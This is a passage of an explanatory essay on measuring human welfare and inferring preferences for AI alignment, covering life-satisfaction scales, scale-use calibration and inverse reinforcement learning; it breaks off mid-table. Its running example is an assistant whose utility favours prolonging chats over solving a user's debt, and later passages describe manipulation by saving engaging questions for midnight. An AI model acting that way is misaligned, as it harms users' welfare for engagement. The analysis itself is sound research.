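Repeated reports of feelings are closer to what hedonists care about. Researchers prompt people several times a day, or have them keep a diary of what they did and how they felt. The OECD recommends asking about the past 24 hours at most, because people misremember how they felt over longer periods. It also recommends separate questions for good and bad feelings, since a person can have plenty of both in one day. Feelings vary with the day of the week and the season, so these surveys need large samples spread over the week. The surveys also leave out what people think of their lives as a whole. For a user in outcome C, a diary might record cheerful evenings with the assistant and anxious mornings when the bills arrive. To combine these into one number, researchers must decide how many cheerful hours make up for an anxious one.

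Objective measures include income, health and education or, in the example, the size of the user's debt and the hours they sleep. These measures do not depend on how someone uses an answer scale, and an objective list theorist might count some of them as part of welfare. But they miss how much each thing matters to the person, and somebody has to choose weights to combine them. The user's debt is unpaid in both C and D, so the two would rank equally on debt, although the user's life satisfaction is 6 in one and 3 in the other.

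Since philosophers disagree about what welfare is, conclusions are safest when they hold for several of these indicators. If users in A are more satisfied, feel better and owe less than users in C, a system that prefers C is at odds with their welfare on most views. If the indicators disagree, a researcher should report the disagreement, because averaging them would hide it. None of the indicators measures what people would choose, which is not always what raises their life satisfaction.

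### What an average assumes

The OECD recommends the mean as the main summary of 0 to 10 answers, since the median and the most common answer barely change on a scale with eleven options. Using the mean to measure welfare assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, that different people use the scale in the same way, and that each person uses it in the same way over time. For some purposes, researchers also need a neutral point, the answer at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

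The example shows how much a conclusion can depend on assuming that the steps between answers are equal. Suppose the user was only slightly better off at 6 than at 3, but much better off at 7 than at 6. We could then relabel the answers 3, 6 and 7 as 3, 4 and 10.

| Outcome | AI utility | Life satisfaction | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |

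One simple way to compare the columns is their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when high values in one column tend to go with high values in the other. To calculate it, subtract each column's mean from its entries, multiply the results row by row and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares. For the original answers, this gives

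12.5 / √(59 × 10.75) = 0.50

and for the relabelled ones

−1.5 / √(59 × 42.75) = −0.03

The system's utility function appears to match the user's welfare moderately well on the original numbers and not at all on the relabelled ones. The loss from C instead of A also grows from 1 point to 6. Points have no fixed size, so it is more informative to compare this loss with another gap. The loss is a third of the gap between C and D in the original column and six times that gap after relabelling. Both columns put the outcomes in the same order, and the user's answers don't show which column is closer to the truth.

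### Can relabelling change who is happier?

Relabelling keeps each person's outcomes in the same order, but it can change the order of group averages. Suppose two users both answer 6, while two others answer 3 and 7. The first pair has the higher average, 6 against 5. With the new labels, the averages are 4 and 6.5, so the second pair has the higher average.

The economists Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that such reversals are almost always possible. Their paper, which a journal published in 2019, starts from the idea that happiness varies continuously and that each answer covers a range of it. They illustrate this with two groups answering a three-option question:

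| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |

Suppose everyone switches from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" at the same level of happiness, which we can call 0, and from "pretty happy" to "very happy" at another level, which we can call 1. If happiness in each group follows a bell curve, the shares in the table determine both curves. Group 1 has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59. Group 2 is happier on average, with a mean of 0.60, but its standard deviation is also larger, at 0.68, so below the 13th percentile its members are less happy than those at the same percentile of Group 1.

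Now replace each level of happiness x with −e^(−kx), where k is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the differences at the bottom, where Group 2 does worse. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new mean is

−e^(−kμ + k²σ²/2)

With these figures, Group 1 has the higher mean whenever k is above about 1.75. Bond and Lang prove that some transformation of this general kind exists whenever the two standard deviations differ, which they almost always do in large samples. If happiness data are only ordinal, every such transformation describes them equally well. Bond and Lang conclude that researchers cannot say which of two groups is happier on average without further assumptions, which they rarely state.

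In a companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) applied the argument to nine prominent findings. One is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth does not make a country happier in the long run. They could reverse the standard results with transformations they considered plausible. None of the nine findings met the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a shape for the distribution.

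The reply by Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research*, separates two things that such a transformation does. It relabels the answers, and it also assumes something about differences between people who give the same answer. For relabelling alone, they derive an exact test. Let hⱼ be the value assigned to answer j, and let F₁(j) and F₂(j) be the shares of each group who choose answer j or a lower one. Then

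mean of Group 2 − mean of Group 1 = Σ (hⱼ₊₁ − hⱼ)(F₁(j) − F₂(j))

where the sum covers every answer except the highest. Relabelling changes the steps hⱼ₊₁ − hⱼ, but they always stay positive. A reversal by relabelling is therefore impossible if and only if the differences F₁(j) − F₂(j) all have the same sign. In other words, one group must have the smaller share of low answers wherever we draw the line between low and high.

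Bond and Lang's two groups pass this test. The share answering "not too happy" is 20% in Group 1 and 19% in Group 2, and the share answering "pretty happy" or lower is 80% in Group 1 and 72% in Group 2. Group 2 therefore ranks higher under every relabelling of the three answers. The reversal comes entirely from differences among people who answered "not too happy", because the bell curve implies that the unhappiest members of Group 2 are worse off than those of Group 1. The survey did not ask how unhappy they were. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals of this kind "highly speculative".

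The two pairs of users fail the test because the first pair has fewer users who answer 3 or lower (none, compared with one in the second pair) but more who answer 6 or lower (both, compared with one). Which pair is happier on average therefore depends on the labels.

Real data can fail it too. In the United States between 1973 and 2006, the share of people who were "very happy" fell as income per person rose, but so did the share who were "not too happy". Kaiser and Vendrik find that average happiness fell slightly if the steps between answers are equal, but rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", which they concede may be plausible. No relabelling makes the rise statistically significant, though. Even in the extreme case where "pretty happy" and "very happy" count as equal, chance alone would produce an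 effect at least as large about 13% of the time.

Researchers still disagree about how much people who give the same answer differ. Bond and Lang are right that ordered answers alone cannot rule out the differences required for a reversal. But those differences come from an assumed curve, and researchers can check for them by asking finer questions. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) did this with about 1,270 people in the UK, asking each person for a 0 to 10 answer and then where within that answer their satisfaction lay. The effects of income, unemployment and other factors were nearly the same with the whole numbers as with the finer answers. In three other datasets, they found a clear conflict for only two of 42 estimates. This favours Kaiser and Vendrik, at least for scales with many options. However, the check assumes equal steps on the finer scale, and a question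 with only three answers leaves more room for hidden differences.

### How unequal are the steps?

Kaiser and Vendrik's test treats every relabelling as equally possible, including one in which moving from 0 to 9 means almost nothing and moving from 9 to 10 means nearly everything. Kaiser and Lepinteur wanted to know how far people really depart from equal steps, so they defined a measure of non-linearity:

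non-linearity = √(variance of the steps / largest possible variance of the steps)

The overall length of the scale stays fixed. The measure is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step spans the whole scale.

Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated in four ways how far people's use of response scales departs from equal steps. In the first, they told a random half of their respondents to treat the scale as linear and compared their life-satisfaction answers with those of the other half. In the second and third, people rated how tall and how heavy they were from 0 to 10 and later reported both in ordinary units, which showed how many centimetres or kilograms each step covered. In the fourth, people set sliders to show how they understood the gaps between answers, and 42% indicated equal steps. The estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. The methods disagreed about which steps were larger, so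 there is no agreed correction, but none suggested a large departure from equal steps. They therefore call values up to 0.15 plausible and values above 0.30 implausible.

What people do also provides evidence. Kaiser and Lepinteur report that an earlier study by Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found that the chance of leaving a job, a partner or a home changes almost linearly with reported satisfaction. This supports equal steps if the chance of leaving is itself linear in actual satisfaction. Bond and Lang object in general to tying happiness to another outcome, because the answer may depend on the outcome chosen. Another outcome, such as suicide, might imply a different spacing.

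Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 72 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained 28,513 estimates of how life satisfaction or happiness varies with some factor. For each estimate, they looked for a relabelling that would reverse its sign, for example by making a harmful factor look beneficial, while keeping the steps as close to equal as possible. Relabellings with a non-linearity of up to 0.15 could reverse 18% of the signs. Allowing any relabelling raised the figure to about 60%.

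These are worst cases, because they count an estimate as reversible if even one relabelling reverses it. Most of the estimates were also for background factors, and the original papers did not print them. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of the estimates that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Relabelling is therefore unlikely to reverse a clear finding about whether something is good or bad for life satisfaction.

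Findings about the relative size of effects are much less reliable. In nine of the papers, Kaiser and Lepinteur could divide the effect of unemployment by the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of household income. Analysts use such ratios to put a money value on things that have no price. Under plausible relabellings, the average ratio ranged from about zero to −10, and Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that these ratios can change by a factor of ten.

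The instability is worst in studies that follow the same people over time. Their estimated effects of income are close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies small changes. In studies that compare different people, the ratio was −2.37 with equal steps and stayed between −1.32 and −3.29. If we read the estimates as cause and effect, a ratio of −2.37 means that it would take about 11 times the income (e^2.37) to make up for being unemployed. Even this narrower range of ratios runs from about 4 to 27 times the income. These results are from the July 2025 version of *Measuring the unmeasurable*, which Kaiser and Lepinteur have since updated, most recently in June 2026.

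We can also use their measure to check how extreme the relabelling in the example was. The relabelling fixed only three of the eleven answers, and if we space the others to keep the non-linearity as low as possible, the non-linearity is 0.20, between the plausible and implausible ranges. If we limit it to 0.15, the correlation between the system's utility and the user's life satisfaction can be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.68. It stays positive, but the match could be weak or fairly good. The loss from C instead of A can be anything from almost nothing to 1.6 times the gap between C and D.

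A researcher who reports only the correlation of 0.50 would therefore claim more precision than the answers support. Giving the range takes little extra work and shows which conclusions depend on assuming equal steps. The conclusion that the user is worse off in C than in A does not depend on that assumption.

### Comparing and adding across people

So far, everyone has used the scale in the same way. For much of the twentieth century, economists doubted that anyone could compare feelings between people. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, they largely gave up measuring how people felt until interest began to return in the 1970s. But a developer whose assistant has millions of users cannot avoid comparing people's feelings, because almost any change to the assistant will help some users and harm others.

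Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, they asked people to rate how dark a grey circle was from 0 to 100. If one person says 60 and another says 75, they probably use the scale differently, since the circle is the same. Other calibration questions were vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that respondents rated as if it were their own. The main sample was 3,358 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each answered 18 calibration questions, half of them visual, and 33 questions about their own wellbeing.

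Benjamin and colleagues found that a straight line describes the differences between people well:

person's answer = shift + stretch × reference person's answer

The shift moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretch determines how much of the scale they use. Suppose one user has a shift of 30 and a stretch of 0.5. When the reference person would answer 70 for A and 60 for C, this user answers 65 and 60. A second user, who answers as the reference person would, gives A 63 and C 70. The raw averages are 64 for A and 65 for C, which favours C. Converting the first user's answers to the reference person's scale gives 70 and 60, so the averages become 66.5 for A and 65 for C, which favours A. Without the correction, the first user's preference for A counts half as much as it should, only because that user avoids the ends of the scale.

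Such habits seem to carry over to questions about wellbeing. People who gave higher ratings to circles and other images also tended to give higher ratings to their own lives, though the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for vignettes. The correlation may be higher for vignettes because they are closer to the subject, but respondents may also have filled in missing details from their own lives, in which case the vignettes would partly measure the wellbeing they were meant to calibrate. Images avoid this problem but capture only habits that apply to all kinds of question. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that these general habits account for about three fifths of the variation in scale use, so correcting for them would leave about two fifths of it.

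Correcting for scale use barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of those for anxiety. Groups of people used the scale similarly around 70, but less so around 55. Life-satisfaction answers, unlike anxiety answers, clustered in a part of the scale that groups used similarly. Correcting for both scale use and random error cut the variance of reported wellbeing between people by more than half. A large gap between an assistant's most and least satisfied users may therefore partly reflect how they answer surveys.

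Scale use also changes over time. When the researchers retested people, typically about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretches had persisted, but only about half of the variation in shifts. A user whose answer rises from 6 to 7 over a month with the assistant may have become more satisfied, or may simply be giving higher answers. Partly for this reason, studies that survey people before and after they start using an AI product need a comparison group. A comparison group would not help if the product changed how people use the scale, for instance by encouraging them to describe everything more positively. Asking calibration questions both times might detect that change.

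In a review of the paper, Kaiser (2025) called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Benjamin and colleagues are preparing a revised version with data from the Understanding America Study, a survey panel.

The other problems remain after calibration. It converts everyone's answers to the reference person's scale, but the steps on that scale may still be unequal. It also assumes that people who agree about circles and vignettes mean the same thing by a given level of life satisfaction. This is reasonable, but nobody can check it directly because there is no independent measure of satisfaction. Even a perfect common scale would not settle how to combine people's welfare. Adding up the answers counts a rise from 2 to 3 the same as a rise from 8 to 9, but many people would give priority to the person at 2. The OECD recommends reporting how unequal the answers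 are, and the share of people below a set threshold, alongside the mean.

### The neutral point

Most of the calculations above use only differences between answers, so they do not require a neutral point. If the same people live equally long in every outcome, subtracting 5 from all their answers does not change any comparison between the averages.

The neutral point matters when outcomes differ in how long people live or how many people there are. Suppose a treatment gives a patient ten more years with a life satisfaction of 3, and one point is one step of life satisfaction for one year. The treatment adds 30 points if 0 is neutral, but subtracts 20 if 5 is neutral, which implies that the patient is better off without it. The OECD's recommended scale does not identify the neutral point, because it has labels only at the ends, and "not at all satisfied" does not mean that life is no longer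 worth living.

Researchers could ask people which answer would be neutral for them, but people may interpret that question differently too. Until there is a better method, a careful researcher would repeat the calculation with several neutral points and report whether the conclusion changes. This is unnecessary for an assistant whose users live through the same month in all four outcomes, but when an AI system advises a hospital on which patients to treat, the ranking of the options could depend on the neutral point.

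## Inferring what people want from their choices

Developers have far more records of people's choices than of their life satisfaction. Users choose when they close the assistant or ask another question, and raters choose when they pick the better of two answers. If people mostly choose what is good for them, these records are evidence about their welfare. Even if people often choose badly, developers might still infer from the records what they want.

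Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, where "reward" stands for whatever the person wants. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high return. IRL requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want, and most of the difficulties come from that assumption.

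### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the person's behaviour, which is the policy p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

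Suppose a user of the assistant has to get up at seven but keeps chatting past midnight, night after night. At least five pairs explain this:

| What the user wants | How the user plans |
|---|---|
| The chat, more than sleep | Plans well |
| Sleep, more than the chat | Gives in to whatever is pleasant now |
| A way out of debt | Plans well, but wrongly expects the next answer to provide one |
| Nothing in particular | Repeats a habit, whatever the result |
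| Sleep, more than the chat | Always does the opposite of what would be best |

All five predict the same behaviour but call for different responses. If the user wants the chat, the assistant should carry on. If the user wants sleep, it should suggest stopping. If the user is waiting for a way out of debt, the assistant should admit that it won't find one tonight.

The last explanation is the first with two reversals. Give the chat a reward of 1 and sleep a reward of 0, and let the planner pick the action with the highest reward. The user chats. Now change the chat's reward to −1 and let the planner pick the action with the lowest reward. The user still chats. The same trick works for any pair. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

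(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a person with the opposite wants and the opposite planner behaves identically. In fact, any reward function at all fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

Watching a person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what they will do in every situation. If the observer also knew that the person planned perfectly, seeing them act in enough different environments would determine the reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. Without that knowledge, new observations fit the same range of explanations as the old ones.

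An assistant that tries to be cautious can still do badly. Suppose the chat and sleep could each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the user. If the assistant carries on, the chat might be worth −1 and sleep 1, so the user loses 2. If it ends the conversation, the values might be reversed, and the user again loses 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. This is an instance of a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to the problem. The theorem is that, whatever policy an agent follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

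### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often use Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. We might hope that this would rule out "the user wants sleep but always does the opposite", which sounds more complicated than "the user wants to chat". To check, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

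The reversed pair passes this test easily. Adding two minus signs to a program that outputs p and R makes it output −p and −R, so the two programs are almost the same length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The simplest pairs are useless in another way. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the person takes and 0 to every other action, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, which implies that the person has never made a mistake. Another combines a reward of 0 for everything with a planner that produces the person's behaviour whatever the reward. Either takes only a few lines of code once the behaviour is written down. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to generate the behaviour.

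A realistic account of a person probably needs more code. It has to include, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about, as they do with the Allais gambles.

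This part of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but only if they already knew which pair was right. The result about reversed wants holds in any language that can express a minus sign briefly.

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about wants and rationality that don't come from observation alone. One might be that what people say calmly the next morning is a better guide to their wants than what they do at midnight. If the user says at breakfast, "I should have gone to bed", this assumption favours the second explanation in the table. Without it, the remark is one more piece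 of behaviour, and a user who always does the opposite of what would be best might say the opposite too. People wouldn't take that possibility seriously about a friend, but an AI system has no reason to dismiss it unless its developers supply one or it picks up the assumption from human writing.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Most IRL methods choose one of three planners in advance. The simplest is optimality, on which people always do what is best for achieving their aims. Boltzmann rationality extends the logistic choice model to decisions with later consequences:

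P(action a in situation s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, and β again sets how closely choices follow value. The third planner, maximal causal entropy, chooses a policy that both earns a high return and keeps its actions unpredictable, with a weight that sets the balance between the two.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which departures from these assumptions an IRL method can tolerate. A method that assumes optimality can tolerate none. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate many more, and will still identify the best policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in each situation, takes the best action most often. But it will recover the person's ranking of all policies only if it is wrong about nothing except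 β. Methods that assume maximal causal entropy fall between these two in how much they can tolerate.

The user in the example does not meet the condition. Suppose that this user would be better off asleep by their own standards, but stays up on eight nights out of ten. With β = 1, the logistic model gives

U(chat) − U(sleep) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

so a researcher would conclude that the user prefers the chat. Another hundred nights of data would make the researcher more confident of the wrong answer. Random slips average out in a large dataset, but a habitual mistake looks exactly like a preference.

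IRL methods also need a discount factor, and a small error in it can matter a great deal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate explain why with a three-state example, which we can adapt to the user. Staying up brings a reward now and a penalty one step later, on the next day. Going to bed brings a reward of 0.

| | Reward tonight | Reward tomorrow | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.89 |
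|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild wants | 1 | −2 | −0.80 | −0.78 |
| Extreme wants | 91 | −102 | −0.80 | 0.22 |

The extreme wants come from adding 90 to tonight's reward and subtracting 100 from tomorrow's. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, these changes cancel, so a user with either set of wants prefers to go to bed, and by the same margin. At γ = 0.89 they don't cancel, and a user with the extreme wants prefers to stay up. Suppose the user has the extreme wants and a discount factor of 0.9, but the researcher assumes 0.89. The researcher sees the user go to bed and wrongly rules out the extreme wants, because at 0.89 a user with those wants would stay up.

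Skalse and Abate prove that something like this can happen however small the error in the discount factor. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. Any error in the discount factor allows a distance of about 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated reward functions. Researchers' estimates of how people discount the future differ by much more than 0.01.

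The same result holds when a researcher is wrong about what people expect from their actions. Suppose the user thinks another hour of chatting has a 50% chance of producing a way out of debt, although the real chance is 10%, and values the lost sleep at 2. The user will stay up if they value a way out of debt at more than 4. A researcher who assumes the user knows the real chance will conclude that the user values a way out of debt at more than 20, or enjoys the chat for its own sake.

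Errors in the behavioural data can be just as damaging. A user who stays up on 51% of nights behaves almost exactly like one who stays up on 49%, but the logistic model assigns them opposite preferences. If both are nearly indifferent, confusing them does little harm. But a rate close to 50% can also come from a strong preference combined with very erratic choices, since the data determine only the product of β and the difference in utility. Skalse and Abate prove that when behaviour varies smoothly with the reward function, as it does in the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, arbitrarily small errors in the data can produce a nearly reversed result.

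These theorems describe the worst case. A researcher could reasonably exclude in advance the extreme wants in the table, which involve a huge gain tonight and a slightly larger loss tomorrow. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the failures, as long as the true one stays in the set. A later, longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who built several known human biases into IRL. They found that unrealistic assumptions could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumptions became more realistic. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead, and ran into serious practical difficulties. Better psychology seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining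 errors are harmless.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

If choices and welfare indicators nearly always agreed, developers could use whichever was easier to collect. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether the two agree with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. They described pairs of options and asked participants which one they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life. In one scenario, a job paying $80,000 a year allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and another paying $140,000 allows only six.

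Overall, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Agreement varied widely between scenarios and groups, as these examples show:

| Scenario (first option or second) | Same option for both | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Sleep or income (national sample) | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income (students) | 75% | 23% | 1% |
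| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The students' figures leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way, and rounding affects some totals. The researchers included the apple and the orange as a check because only enjoyment seemed to be at stake, and the few disagreements went in both directions. In the other rows, nearly all went the same way. Among the students choosing a career, 62% expected to be happier following their interest, but only 30% said they would choose it. An assistant that based career advice on students' choices would recommend the practical path to most of them, while one that based it on their expected happiness would recommend following their interest.

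In all seven scenarios that offered more money in return for something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Economists use life-satisfaction surveys to estimate the money value of things, such as the cost of unemployment. If money counts for less in people's satisfaction than in their choices, these estimates will tend to be higher than what people would pay.

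The study's choices were hypothetical, and it measured the happiness people predicted, which may differ from what they would feel. Answering both questions might also encourage people to be consistent, so the researchers asked some people only one. They also surveyed some students twice to allow for careless answers. The estimates changed, but expected happiness still strongly predicted choice, and the disagreements were still systematic.

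To find out what else people cared about, Benjamin and colleagues asked students how each option would affect other aspects of their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness helped to explain choices that it did not. Some of these aspects, such as purpose and control, could be part of the person's own welfare on an objective list theory. Family happiness is at least partly about other people's welfare. A gap between choice and happiness therefore doesn't by itself show that somebody has made a mistake.

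Choices and reported happiness can also differ because of timing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, point out that a choice reflects what people expect from now on, while a happiness question may capture only how things are at present. They contrast two experiments on generosity. In one, people randomly assigned to spend money on somebody else were happier later that day than people assigned to spend it on themselves, which might suggest that keeping our money is a mistake. In the other, people assigned to donate money were happier at the end of the session but less happy four weeks later than those who received it. Similarly, a user who gives up a pleasant chat to fill in a repayment form may report a worse evening without having chosen badly.

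### An index weighted by preferences

Researchers can combine people's choices with their survey answers. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find what they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015), the economists behind the choice experiments doubted that these four questions, or any other small set, measure wellbeing adequately. They proposed asking about many aspects of life and weighting each by how much people care about it.

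In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) compiled a long list of aspects of well-being from the work of psychologists, philosophers and economists. They then had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of bundles that differed in several aspects at once. They used these choices to estimate each aspect's relative marginal utility, which is how much a small improvement in it is worth compared with a small improvement in another. Happiness and life satisfaction had high estimates, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedoms.

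These estimates become the weights in an index. For small changes,

change in index = w₁ × change in aspect 1 + w₂ × change in aspect 2 + …

Take an invented index with only two aspects, happiness and financial security, each rated from 0 to 10. Suppose that people split evenly between a bundle with three more points of happiness and one with two more points of security. Under the logistic model, an even split means equal utility, so three times the weight of happiness equals twice the weight of security. If the weights add up to 1, they are 0.4 for happiness and 0.6 for security. Treating the weights as constant across the whole scale, for simplicity, we can score the four outcomes of the month with the assistant:

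| Outcome | Happiness | Security | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: solved, user stops | 6 | 8 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 |
| B: solved, user stays | 7 | 8 | 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.6 |
| C: unsolved, pleasant chats | 8 | 4 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 |
| D: unsolved, user leaves | 3 | 3 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.0 |

C has the happiest evenings but ranks third, because people in this example care more about security. C would overtake A if the weight of happiness rose above two thirds. The index therefore shows that the ranking depends on how much weight happiness gets, which the researcher infers from people's choices rather than setting it personally.

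The method also has problems with both its ratings and its weights. As with life satisfaction, the steps on the rating scale may be unequal, and people may use the scale differently. The weights come from hypothetical choices, and they will be wrong if those choices are mistaken. They may also not fit a particular person, since someone deep in debt may value another point of security much more than the average respondent does. If the list of aspects leaves out something important, such as friendship, the index will too, and if two items overlap, people may count the same benefit twice.

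### Should AI serve preferences at all?

The main argument for following people's preferences is that it respects their judgement. People usually know more about their lives than a developer does, and they want different things. An assistant that follows their preferences can help one student become a musician and another become an accountant without deciding whose life is better. Preferences also cover concerns that a welfare indicator leaves out, such as the happiness of the person's family. Economists have also long inferred preferences from choices.

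Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise this approach, which they call "preferentist". They accept that economists have used it very successfully, but argue that it represents human values poorly. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and these values may have no common measure. A student deciding whether to fly home for Thanksgiving or save the fare may have no fixed rate for trading time with family against money. A survey that forces a choice will produce a rate anyway, as the one used for the index above did.

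Preferences also change with time and context. A user may want to keep chatting at midnight but wish at breakfast that they had slept, and an instruction to satisfy the user's preferences doesn't specify which one to follow. Expected utility theory doesn't settle this, because it requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so it allows even a consistent wish to harass a neighbour. Adding up many people's preferences raises further problems, since people can gain by misreporting what they want, and the total may not match anyone's idea of what is fair.

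Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant. We already judge people this way. A good debt counsellor helps a client make a plan and doesn't prolong meetings to keep the client company, even if the client would enjoy that. An assistant held to a similar standard might mention the time at midnight and offer to continue tomorrow, without first working out which of the five explanations is true.

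This makes the problem of inference less urgent, but it doesn't remove the need to know what people want. A counsellor who never found out what clients cared about would be a bad one. People who negotiate a standard bring their own preferences, and those with more power may get more of what they want. Standards can also be wrong, as professional norms have sometimes been, and one way to find out is to check whether people fare worse under them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and a research agenda, and do not claim a decisive argument.

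Role-specific standards would also change what researchers compare. A standard such as "do not prolong a conversation to keep the user" gives them no number to compare with a utility function, but they can check whether the system breaks it. The assistant in the invented example would have an incentive to break it, because its utility is highest for C, in which the user keeps chatting and the problem stays unsolved.

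### Correcting misinformed and manipulated preferences

Defenders of preferences can reply to at least some of these objections that the preferences that matter are those behind what Benjamin and colleagues call idealised choices. People would make these choices if they had full information, enough time to think, and no temptation. Nobody can observe idealised choices, so economists look for real choices that come close to them. The best candidates have high stakes and no temptation, and people make them repeatedly and see the results. A midnight decision about one more question does badly by this standard, since the stakes look small, the temptation is strong, and the bad effects come the next day.

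When the problem is users' beliefs, a developer could address it fairly directly by telling them how often another hour of chatting has led to a way out of debt, and seeing whether they still stay up. Survey answers also help, because people give them after experiencing at least some of the consequences. If users who stayed up are consistently less satisfied the following week than similar users who did not, that is some evidence that they misjudged how staying up would affect them.

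Temptation is harder to correct for, because someone has to decide which of the user's conflicting choices to trust. Letting users set a time limit in the morning favours what they want then over what they want later in the day. This seems right for most people, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A shy user might sincerely plan to spend less time talking and be better off for breaking the plan.

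An AI system may also cause the bad choices. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest treating a system as manipulative when it pushes people into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. An assistant that saves its most interesting question for midnight, when the user is too tired to resist, would be manipulative by this definition. But to apply the definition, an observer must already know what the user wants, and behaviour alone cannot establish that.

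The definition also takes the user's wants as given, but an assistant might change them. After a month of using one, someone who never cared for late-night conversation may sincerely want it every evening. An IRL method trained on the user's recent behaviour would infer this new preference, and by that standard the assistant serves the user well. Developers can detect such a change by recording what people want before they start using the assistant, and by comparing them later with similar people who never used it. This does not settle whether the change is bad, because people also acquire new wants from good teachers and friends, and may be glad of them.

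## Matching the AI's concepts to what people care about

In the invented example, each of four outcomes had an AI utility and a life-satisfaction answer. This comparison works only if the assistant and the user divide the month into the same four outcomes. The assistant's model of the world might represent only whether the user is still chatting and whether the debt still comes up, with nothing that corresponds to "problem solved".

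The set of things and properties in a model is its ontology, and researchers call a difference of this kind an ontology mismatch. Suppose the assistant's model has three outcomes, and researchers find out how often each one coincides with the user's A, B, C and D:

| Outcome in the assistant's model | What it covers | Average life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Still chatting, debt no longer comes up | B (50%), C (50%) | 6.5 |
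| Still chatting, debt comes up | C (100%) | 6.0 |
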